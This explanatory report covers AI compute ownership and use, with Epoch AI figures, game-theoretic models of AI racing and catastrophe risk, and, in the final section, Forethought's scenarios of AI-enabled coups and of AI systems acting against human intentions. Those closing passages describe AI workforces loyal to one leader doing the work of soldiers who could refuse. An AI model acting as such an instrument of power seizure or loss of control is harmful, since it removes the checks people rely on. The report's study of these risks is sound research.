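# Who Controls AI Computing Power, and How That Affects AI Risk

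## Who owns and who uses AI computing power

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI, and also the amount of calculation they provide. Developers of the most capable AI systems need a great deal of it, and a few American companies own most of the world's supply. Governments and armed forces own smaller amounts and rent capacity from these companies, which governments also regulate.

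People disagree about whether this pattern of ownership makes an AI catastrophe more likely. They mostly have in mind AI systems that act against human intentions and can no longer be stopped, or a small group that uses AI to take power others can no longer check. Some blame rivalry between the owners, and others blame the concentration of ownership. Proposed remedies range from having fewer, closely supervised owners to spreading the hardware much more widely.

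### Counting compute

AI models run on specialised processors that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and demand still exceeds supply, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI progress. Developers use the chips in three ways. Training sets a model's internal parameters by running it on large amounts of data. Experiments are the many smaller runs that researchers do to find out what is worth training. Inference is running the finished model, for customers or for the developer's own staff.

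Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* explains that the same fleets of chips handle experiments, training and inference, so outsiders can infer little about a fleet's purpose from its size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. In 2024, research took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments, with less going to final training runs.

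Because chips differ in speed, AI computing power is usually counted in H100-equivalents, named after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. (8-bit numbers are a coarse, fast format that suits AI work.) Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with one million H100-equivalents could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model in 2023.

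The unit measures a theoretical maximum. Memory, the links between chips and the software all affect how much of that maximum a user gets, and Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training and less accurate for other work. Usable capacity can differ greatly from raw compute. Over one recent year, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

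### The owners

At the end of 2025, five companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of those came from TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself, while the other four companies got most of their compute from Nvidia chips. Companies outside this group own much less. Epoch AI puts CoreWeave, the largest specialised AI cloud company, at about 850,000 H100-equivalents, and xAI, which has since merged with SpaceX, at about 550,000.

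Companies rarely say how many chips they have bought, so Epoch AI estimates their purchases from the sellers' figures. Nvidia tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its biggest customers (slightly over half from the top five in the quarter that ended in January 2026). Financial analysts estimate how that share divides among them, and Epoch AI checks the result against each company's total capital spending. The combined figure for the five is fairly reliable because it is based on Nvidia's own statements, but the split between individual companies, such as Amazon and Google, is less certain. Chips also count as owned once the seller books the revenue, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches them on.

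The ownership data stop at the end of 2025, but sales figures run later. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the compute in newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The world's stock tripled during 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so roughly 13 million were added that year. If additions grew 2.5-fold again, 2026 would add more than 30 million. By this rough estimate, most of the AI compute in existence in December 2026 would be too new to appear in the ownership data. The hyperscalers' share may have risen or fallen since those data end. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, double the quarter before. But Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's growth around the turn of the year came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers, and that Broadcom planned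 to sell TPUs to outside buyers such as the AI developer Anthropic.

### The users

Owning chips and using them are separate roles. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers (companies that build the most capable general models), own very little of the hardware they run on. They are tenants. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs sit inside companies with enormous fleets, but share them with the rest of the business. SpaceXAI, the former xAI, owns most of what it uses. Epoch AI estimates what each of the five had at its disposal in December 2025, for research, training and inference together:

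| Developer | Compute in use, median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly Meta's, some rented |
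| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

The quality of the evidence varies widely between rows. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the researchers convert that into chips. Part of the evidence for Anthropic is an internal memo from its rival OpenAI that put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because the researchers know the parent company's total fleet fairly well but have to guess how the company divides it. OpenAI has the highest median, but nobody outside the companies can say with confidence that it had more computing power than DeepMind.

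The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 31% of the 20 million that chip makers had sold by then, though not all of those were running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were in operation if chips take one quarter to install, and about 12 million if they take two. The five developers' share would then be 38% or 51%, so it was probably less than half unless installation was slow. CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to weeks during 2025, which supports the 38% figure, but Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company takes delivery, which would lengthen the delay between sale and use. The developers' totals also leave out the chips that Microsoft, Amazon and others use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers. Epoch AI thinks those could add up to another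 5% of the world total.

Much of the remaining computing power is used to rank advertisements and posts. Google and Meta run large models that choose what each user sees, and outside estimates for mid-2025 put these recommender systems at about half of Meta's AI compute. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which rents to outside customers and also serves Google's own Gemini models to businesses. Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown of the rest. It probably includes compute used by smaller developers, by companies that run open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), and for AI in images, biology and robotics.

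Anthropic and OpenAI, the two big tenants, have been growing faster than the rest of the industry. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Some of Anthropic's landlords are also its competitors. In spring 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had built for its own models, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. Google also rents computing power to Anthropic while competing with it through DeepMind. How much power a landlord has over a tenant depends partly on the lease, and cannot be determined from the ownership figures alone.

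### From public laboratories to companies

Companies' share of total AI supercomputer performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in early 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Machines with mixed ownership or substantial state funding account for the rest. These figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which uses a dataset of about 500 systems. The dataset includes a system if it stood on a single campus and reached at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine of its day.

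In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It had 27,648 Nvidia chips, cost about $200 million and served many branches of science. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and more than fifty times Summit's performance. The leading public systems grew 1.9-fold a year, while the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about eight. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to a cycle in which commercially useful models attracted investment in larger machines, which then produced models that attracted more investment.

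The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and coverage is uneven, with about half of Meta's capacity included and none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues suspect that they understate the shift toward company ownership, since governments publish more about their systems than companies do. However, any classified military systems would also be missing, which would overstate the shift. The change is large enough that its direction is hard to doubt, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

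### Countries, governments and armed forces

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 10%, depending on what they count. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. That figure excludes chips smuggled into China despite US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to the country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for the smuggled chips, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median raises China's share to between 8% and 9%. A separate method, which uses customs records and includes chips made in China, gives a similar share of about 10% for the period since 2022, compared with 72% for the United States. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new compute reached 78%, according to a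 Taiwanese news report on the customs data by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

Larger figures for China's share usually use a different unit. Its share is about 18% by number of chips, because many of its chips are weak. Measured in gigawatts of electricity, it is 11.5%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* explains in a footnote that Chinese hardware uses more power for the same work. The same forecast puts Europe at roughly 5%. All of these counts leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, which US rules generally permit, and Epoch AI's smuggling figures leave them out too. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on verified Chinese systems as a lower bound because outsiders can see so little.

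None of these figures measure what the Chinese or American state owns. In Epoch AI's data, "China" means companies based in China. Liu and Turobov (2026) point out in *AI supply chain country report* that neither the location of a firm's headquarters nor that of its operations establishes government control by itself. Headquarters and operations can also be in different countries. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the positions the report maps in the AI supply chain, while only one mapped position is located in Switzerland.

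How much AI computing power governments own is poorly documented. The closest thing to an estimate is the 15% public share in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, which includes universities and probably overstates the government share. Nvidia uses the marketing term "sovereign AI" for projects meant to give countries other than the United States their own AI capacity, and these brought in 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. According to Epoch AI, governments champion these projects but corporations generally own them.

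There is even less data on armed forces. Neither dataset separates military machines from other public ones or from the large share whose owners are unnamed. Epoch AI also credits chips in a commercial cloud to the cloud company, whoever rents them, so a defence ministry that ran all its AI on Amazon's or Microsoft's servers would not appear in the figures. Companies own most of the world's AI compute, and public bodies can rent some of it, but the public data do not show how much compute armed forces have in total or how much of it is owned rather than rented.

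All owners of AI compute depend on a small group of suppliers. Nvidia designs the chips that provide most of the world's AI compute. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates the advanced wafers and does the packaging that joins processor and memory, according to Epoch AI. Its factories make about 90% of advanced chips, according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*. TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. Europe 2031 forecasts that a shortage of these machines will be the main limit on compute growth up to 2031.

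### Self-interest, and how ownership could lead to risk

Arguments about compute and catastrophe often assume that the owners of compute are self-interested, meaning only that their decisions count their own profit, security or power and leave out much of the harm to others. Suppose a decision brings an owner a gain G and causes a total harm H, of which the owner bears a fraction s. A purely self-interested owner goes ahead whenever G is greater than sH. Someone who counted everyone's gains and losses would go ahead only if G plus other people's gains exceeded H. If the gain is 10, the harm is 100 and the owner bears 5% of the harm, the owner compares 10 with 5 and goes ahead, although the world loses overall unless others gain at least 90.

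Owners count different things in G and s. A firm counts revenue, its market position and its own survival. It counts harm to outsiders when that harm leads to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. A government counts national security, economic growth and its hold on office. It has reason to care about harm to its citizens to the extent that they can vote it out or otherwise resist, and much less reason to care about harm to foreigners. A military counts readiness and advantage over an adversary, and weighs civilian harm as far as the law and its commanders require.

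In each case, the conscience of the people in charge can raise s, as can law and reputation. The definition therefore allows for degrees, and it leaves open how closely any particular company or ministry fits it. It covers those who rent computing power as well as those who own it. Self-interest can also favour safety, because an owner that would be among the victims of a catastrophe has a selfish reason to avoid one.

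Ownership could affect the risk in three ways. The most discussed is racing, in which developers move faster than they would if they could rely on rivals to slow down too. Racing requires several competitors within reach of each other. The table of users includes five developers that fit this description, with fleets that differ by less than a factor of three at the medians. Companies that rent computing power matter here as much as those that own it, since OpenAI and Anthropic decide how fast to develop on hardware that belongs to others.

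Another channel is the seizure of power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, but a group with enough compute might use AI systems to do their work instead. This risk depends mainly on who can direct the chips or cut them off at the critical moment, which might be the owner, the tenant or the state where the data center is located.

The last channel is influence over what gets built, which matters even if nobody is racing or plotting. Compute is scarce, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the early months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Whoever allocates compute decides which models developers train, which customers they serve and which research has to wait. When the leading machine was at Oak Ridge, a public laboratory made some of those choices. Now a university group that wants a few thousand chips to study how models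 fail is bidding against companies that run advertising systems and chatbots with a billion users.

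## The view that rivalry between self-interested owners is the main danger

Some people think AI is dangerous mainly because several developers are racing to build the most capable systems. A chip that is training a stronger model cannot also run experiments on how models fail, so putting more compute into speed leaves less for safety research. The developer that finishes first gets the reward, but a catastrophe would hit everyone, including the labs that had been careful. Each developer therefore has a reason to put more compute into speed than it would want all of them to put in.

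*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies this argument to states as well as companies. It is faster and easier to develop a very capable AI system without regard for safety, so a race would leave less time and money for safety research. It would also make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research. Officials might come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

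The formal version of the argument goes back to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams decide how much safety to give up for speed. The danger can grow with the number of teams and with the enmity between them, meaning how much worse each team thinks a rival's victory would be than its own. Economists published several more complex models in 2026, but a very small game can show the logic.

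### A toy game

This game is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates of anything. There are N labs with equal amounts of compute. Lab i puts a share x_i of its compute into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is x_i/X, where X is the sum of all the labs' shares. The probability of a catastrophe is the average share, X/N. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no catastrophe, and in every other case a lab gets nothing. Lab i's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the chance that no catastrophe happens:

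(x_i/X) × (1 − X/N) = x_i/X − x_i/N

Adding speed raises the first term at a rate of (X − x_i)/X² and lowers the payoff through the second at a rate of 1/N. The lab stops adding speed when the two rates are equal. If every lab makes the same choice x, then X = Nx and the condition gives x = (N − 1)/N. Each lab puts 1/2 of its compute into speed when there are two labs, 2/3 when there are three and 4/5 when there are five. The catastrophe probability equals the average share, so it rises from 50% to 67% to 80%.

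The labs would all do better if they could agree on one share for everybody, and they would choose a share close to zero. Each lab would still win with probability 1/N, because nobody gets ahead when they all speed up together, and the prize would almost certainly survive. With three labs, each lab's expected payoff would be nearly 1/3, compared with 1/9 when they race.

Part of the problem is the hazard externality, the catastrophe risk that one developer creates for everyone else. In the three-lab game, each lab bears only a third of the expected loss that its speed causes the three labs together. If it had to count the whole loss, it would put 2/5 of its compute into speed instead of 2/3. It would still put some compute into speed because that would take the prize away from its rivals.

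The game leaves out time, so a lab cannot wait for safety research to improve, and nobody benefits from getting AI sooner. The labs choose once and never react to each other, and the public does not appear. A losing lab also gets nothing whether its rival wins safely or everyone suffers a disaster, which is an odd assumption because the disaster would harm the losing lab too. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* makes this last point. A lab that would rather see its rival win than see anyone cause a disaster may decide that cutting corners is not worth it. In the toy game, suppose a rival's safe win is worth b to a lab, compared with 1 for its own. The equilibrium share of compute put into speed becomes (1 − b)(N − 1)/N, so with b at one half, three labs put only 1/3 of their compute into speed. The danger depends on how much more a lab values its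 own safe win than a rival's, which is also what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's enmity measures.

### More rivals and more resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) add timing to the problem in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models firms trying to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. If a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the industry spends a larger share on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster when it does.

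The toy game suggests why. When two labs compete, each has a 50% chance of winning and therefore a lot to lose from a catastrophe. When ten compete, each has a 10% chance, so it has much less expected gain to lose and nine rivals to take the prize from.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they expect to lose but race anyway. The same happens in the toy game if a catastrophe makes every lab lose an amount equal to the prize. With two labs, each puts a quarter of its compute into speed and expects to gain 1/8. With three, each puts in a third and expects to lose 1/9. But if one of the three gave up on speed and the others didn't, it would expect to lose 2/9, because it could no longer win but would still face the risk the others create. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the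 economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while investing billions in development. It also gives them a selfish reason to support regulation, because a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to keep up.

The critical size matters for policy on compute. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer below the critical size and more dangerous above it. Firms that expect to gain from AGI want it soon. If they have plenty of resources, it will come soon anyway, so they can spend more on safety. Firms that expect to lose from AGI have a reason to delay it. But if every firm has plenty of resources, one firm's restraint hardly delays AGI, so that firm might as well try to win.

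A cap on each company's compute could therefore help in a race with many companies and backfire in a race with few. Nobody has measured where the boundary lies for real companies. In the toy game, it falls between two and three labs when the harm from a catastrophe equals the value of the prize, and between four and five when the harm is a tenth of that. The world has about five leading developers, so a cap could help or backfire depending on how much of a catastrophe's harm their owners take into account.

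Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities. In the model, consolidation can improve welfare, but only in some environments. The same holds for a cautious public entrant, meaning a government project that puts safety before speed. Although it adds a competitor, such a project offers a safer route to AGI, and UChicago Harris reports that its presence can also encourage private firms to be more careful. The benefit depends on the project staying cautious, because one as intent on winning as the companies are would only add another competitor to the race.

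### How much faster racing makes development

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how large the effect could be under one set of assumptions. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a lab moving at full speed uses 50% of its compute for capability research (which produces stronger models), 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers.

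Danger comes partly from using capable models, which adds risk every month, and partly from training stronger ones whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks. In the main calibration, a year of research cuts the hazard of every later model to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down therefore lets people learn more about making stronger models safe before they arrive, but it also prolongs exposure to existing models.

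In the main results of Gan's model, every lab's safety share stays at 5%, so compute taken away from capability research goes to customers. Safety improves because researchers have more time. This differs from the usual argument that speed uses up chips that safety research could have had, and it means the case for slowing down depends on how much safety researchers learn per month. If they learn nothing, delay only adds exposure, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

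Gan then asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. For labs acting together under a common rule, the reduction has to be at least r, the monthly discount rate, since the only cost of delay is that profits come later. For each of N racing labs it has to be at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the whole industry would be worth after a safe takeoff. With three labs, r is 0.25% a month. The hazard externality adds 0.5 points, because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times the reduction before it will wait. The contest for the prize adds another 7.5. A racing lab therefore refuses a month's delay unless it cuts the hazard by 8.3%, which is 33 times what the labs would require if they decided together. Gan calls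 the difference the racing wedge.

| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
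| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The comparison between 18 and 69 months needs care because, under the common rule, labs almost stop capability research, and takeoff finishes in under six years only because their total compute doubles every six months. It is hard to imagine a government imposing such a rule. The version limited to a year's delay is closer to what a government might try, and it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. The common rule is also best only for the labs as a group, since it doesn't account for what customers would gain from better models or the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

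The 75% figure and the 18-month takeoff are inputs taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes the numbers as a scenario. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then works out how strong the contest must be to make them do so. The model therefore cannot show that a prize drives real labs. It does show that, if the danger is this great and self-interested labs still go this fast, something much stronger than impatience and the hazard externality must be pushing them.

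Racing raises the probability of catastrophe from 6% under the common rule to 75%, both because labs compete for the prize and because each counts only part of the hazard its own research creates. If speed no longer affected who won, the probability would fall to 12%. If labs still competed for the prize but each counted all the hazard it created, the probability would fall to 33%. Either change removes most of the extra risk because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard acts as if every gain from speed were three times as large. The share of the extra risk that comes from competing for the prize therefore depends on which cause is removed first. Averaged over the two orders, it is 65%.

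With a full-speed risk of 25%, that average falls to 44%, and the common rule reduces the risk from 25% to about 4%. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality would be enough to push labs past the 50% share without any prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. At those levels, self-interested labs would still go faster than if they decided jointly, but explaining this would not require a contest for a prize.

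Other changes affect the direction of the result less. With a 36-month takeoff, three racing labs still face a 75% risk, and the common rule still lowers it to 4%. With a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes 50% the labs' best choice. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength in those short takeoffs, the labs put everything they don't devote to safety into capability research.

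The effect of adding labs is also less certain than the table suggests. Going from two labs to three raises the research share from 11% to 50%, and a fourth lab raises it to the 95% ceiling, where labs have no compute left for customers. Real companies would hesitate to stop serving customers, but labs in the model earn no money they care about from doing so. These rows also assume that a new lab adds no hazard by itself if research shares stay the same. Gan also tests the case where each new lab adds its own hazard. With more than three labs, each may then do less capability research, but total risk still rises in every case tested, up to five labs.

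Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, while Gan gives every new lab its own compute. Both find that risk rises with the number of rivals. The result is more credible because two different models produce it, although both assume a reward for getting ahead and a shared loss.

### Whether rivals can slow down on their own

In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves fairly little. If one of three labs alone adopts the pace that a common rule would set, the other two cut capability research only from 50% to 35% of their compute. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. A smaller slowdown might even backfire. With three labs, rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what a surviving lab has without it, but speed up if it is worth less.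 In Gan's main calibration, the prize is worth exactly three times as much. UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a firm that credibly commits to caution can lead its competitors to slow down, leaving all of them better off.

Devoting more compute to safety does not remove the pressure either. When every lab in Gan's model must use 25% of its compute for safety, racing labs put the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, could therefore lower the risk in the model without slowing the race.

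Complete openness would slow the race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, so speed would no longer win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all the others and increase the danger they pose, which would give each lab a reason to weigh the total danger. The labs would then settle on the same pace as they would under a common rule. Releasing an open-weight model is much less open than this, because it reveals a finished product but can leave out the research behind it. Gan points out that labs could regain a head start by publishing late, that they would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would also read the published findings.

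The labs in Gan's model choose one research share and keep to it, but real companies can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this behavior. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold, representing the progress of safety research and of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while both firms are below the threshold. Once either firm passes it, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good, and this risk can grow with the leader's distance above the threshold.

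In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises, with α larger than β. When both firms are at the safety threshold, racing instead of keeping to the pace of safety makes each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If only one firm slows to that pace, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α, which is larger because its rival keeps advancing. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the "effective hazard", a single constant rate that summarises the risk of racing forever.

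When the effective hazard is below the first number, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. Between the two numbers, both are equilibria. Above the second number, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, because even a firm whose rival always races would do better to slow down for a while.

Surprisingly, firms are less likely to cooperate when the risk is low compared with the growth in profits. If two firms race forever, a disaster eventually becomes certain however small the hazard, but they race anyway because they expect to earn enough before it happens. Restraint is easier when safety improves faster and when firms are more patient. It would also be easier if firms counted some of society's losses, which the model assumes they ignore. If safety has already fallen too far behind, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too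 much growth and facing too much risk in the meantime.

Fudenberg and Koh give a numerical example of the middle range, with g at one half, α at 2 and β at 1. The two boundaries are then 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If a firm with a small lead slows down against a rival that never will, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit rate. Racing immediately would earn it 0.3448, so it races. If the rival would slow down after catching up, the firm would do better to wait for it.

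Debates about AI often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this picture to those who favour racing and disputes it, as does *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*. The picture is wrong in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm wants to slow down if the other will and to race if it won't. The firms need confidence in each other more than they need someone to force them to slow down, and the threat of returning to a race can be enough to keep them both from speeding up.

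It is hard for companies to be confident that a rival is holding back when its most capable models are kept inside the company. If a rival's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, after a fixed delay, a firm that secretly goes back to full speed gains a lead before anyone can respond. If safety advances at half of full speed, a six-month delay allows a hidden lead worth three months of full-speed work. Restraint fails at any delay when the hazard is low and survives any delay when the hazard is high enough. For hazards in between, Fudenberg and Koh find a maximum delay beyond which restraint breaks down. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as those from the testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay.

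Earlier models give less support to the idea that openness about capabilities helps. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams took more risks the more they knew about each other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled countries racing to use a dangerous military technology. They found that countries compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they learn they are nearly level. On balance, public information is usually less risky. In a one-time race, a firm that sees a rival close behind has a reason to gamble. If firms can keep adjusting their speed, each can also use what it sees to make its restraint conditional on its rival's.

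### The size of the prize

The argument assumes a reward for being ahead, but not that the winner takes everything. In Gan's main case, a lab a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third when all three are level. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no single prize, only higher profits for a more capable firm. The strength of the reward still matters a great deal. If a head start counts for half as much in Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%, and if it counts for twice as much, the probability rises to 81%. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead has a large effect on who wins.

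The reward for winning may be smaller than racers think. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers, mainly with countries in mind. The opinion essay *The AGI Windfall Mirage* calls the first lab's expected windfall an illusion. It also reports that SpaceX, which includes xAI, told investors in a stock-market filing that its total possible market was $28.5 trillion, with about 80% of that from business applications, although the whole world market for IT and software is only $5–6 trillion. Even if the windfall is an illusion, companies will race for it as long as the people who allocate their compute believe in it.

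A larger prize does not necessarily attract more competitors. Naudé and Dimitri (2019), in *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, find that when the winner takes everything and everyone has to pay for research, only the most competitive teams enter. At the present cost of compute, this could keep the number of serious competitors small even without government limits.

Sharing the prize would reduce the pressure more directly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* analyses a proposal for AI firms to commit to giving away a large part of any extremely high profits, so that losing the race would matter less. In Gan's model, halving the prize's share of the industry's value lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. The model does not include this policy, so the figures give only a rough idea of its possible effect.

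### Who bears the harm

The argument also assumes that every lab suffers from a catastrophe, whoever causes it. This is often wrong for ordinary failures, because a company whose product makes expensive mistakes loses customers to its rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should therefore lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality. It finds that companies neglect research on rare catastrophic risks, because the benefit comes late, if at all, while they are competing for market share now. Since the rivalry argument is about catastrophes, evidence that competition has made chatbots more reliable does not count much against it. Confining the harm to the lab that causes it might not completely solve the problem either, since participants in *Falling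 Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) often chose the unsafe option even when the risk to themselves was as high as 90%.

The models probably understate how much of a catastrophe's harm labs would ignore. Labs in the models count only their own losses, so even labs that coordinated perfectly would go faster than the public would want. The level of danger depends on the average lab in the toy game and in Gan's main case, but on the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the possibility that the least cautious developer determines the outcome. More labs would then mean more risk, even if none of them was racing. If each lab had an independent 10% chance of being reckless enough to cause a disaster, the risk would be 19% with two labs and 41% with five.

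### The winner's power

These models all assume that the only danger is an accident or a loss of control. One lab collects the prize, the others get less, and what the winner does next has no effect on anyone's safety, so monopoly looks ideal. A single lab in the toy game would put almost nothing into speed. In Gan's formula, a single lab would accept the same delays as labs under a common rule, because it has no rivals to beat and there is no hazard externality among labs.

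This assumption works poorly when the prize is very large. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats the leading developers as broadly rational people who believe that whoever wins the race will decide humanity's fate. That belief would explain why they race so hard. If they are right, an outcome where one company has that power and nobody is left to check how the company uses it is a success in the models.

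## The view that a few owners could use AI to seize power

A company could win the AI race without causing an accident and still be dangerous, because its leaders could use its AI to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed case for this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, an AI strategy research organisation. They think heads of leading AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to stage such a coup, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

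People who hold this view argue that coups have always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers, officials and workers can refuse to help even a dictator. Mature democracies rarely see coups, partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI could do the work these people might refuse.

Seizing power this way would take very capable AI. Forethought's April 2025 report describes systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. AI was far from that level when the report came out, though many researchers and industry leaders thought it could plausibly get there within five or ten years.

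### Three ways to do without cooperation

Forethought's first risk factor is an AI workforce that is loyal to one leader. Human soldiers have their own limits on what they will do, but someone has to decide whose orders an AI soldier follows, and the person already in charge has a lot of influence over that decision. A head of state who commands the armed forces can reasonably ask that military AI obey them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country rushes to buy AI-controlled robots during a crisis. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never decide which takes priority when the two conflict.

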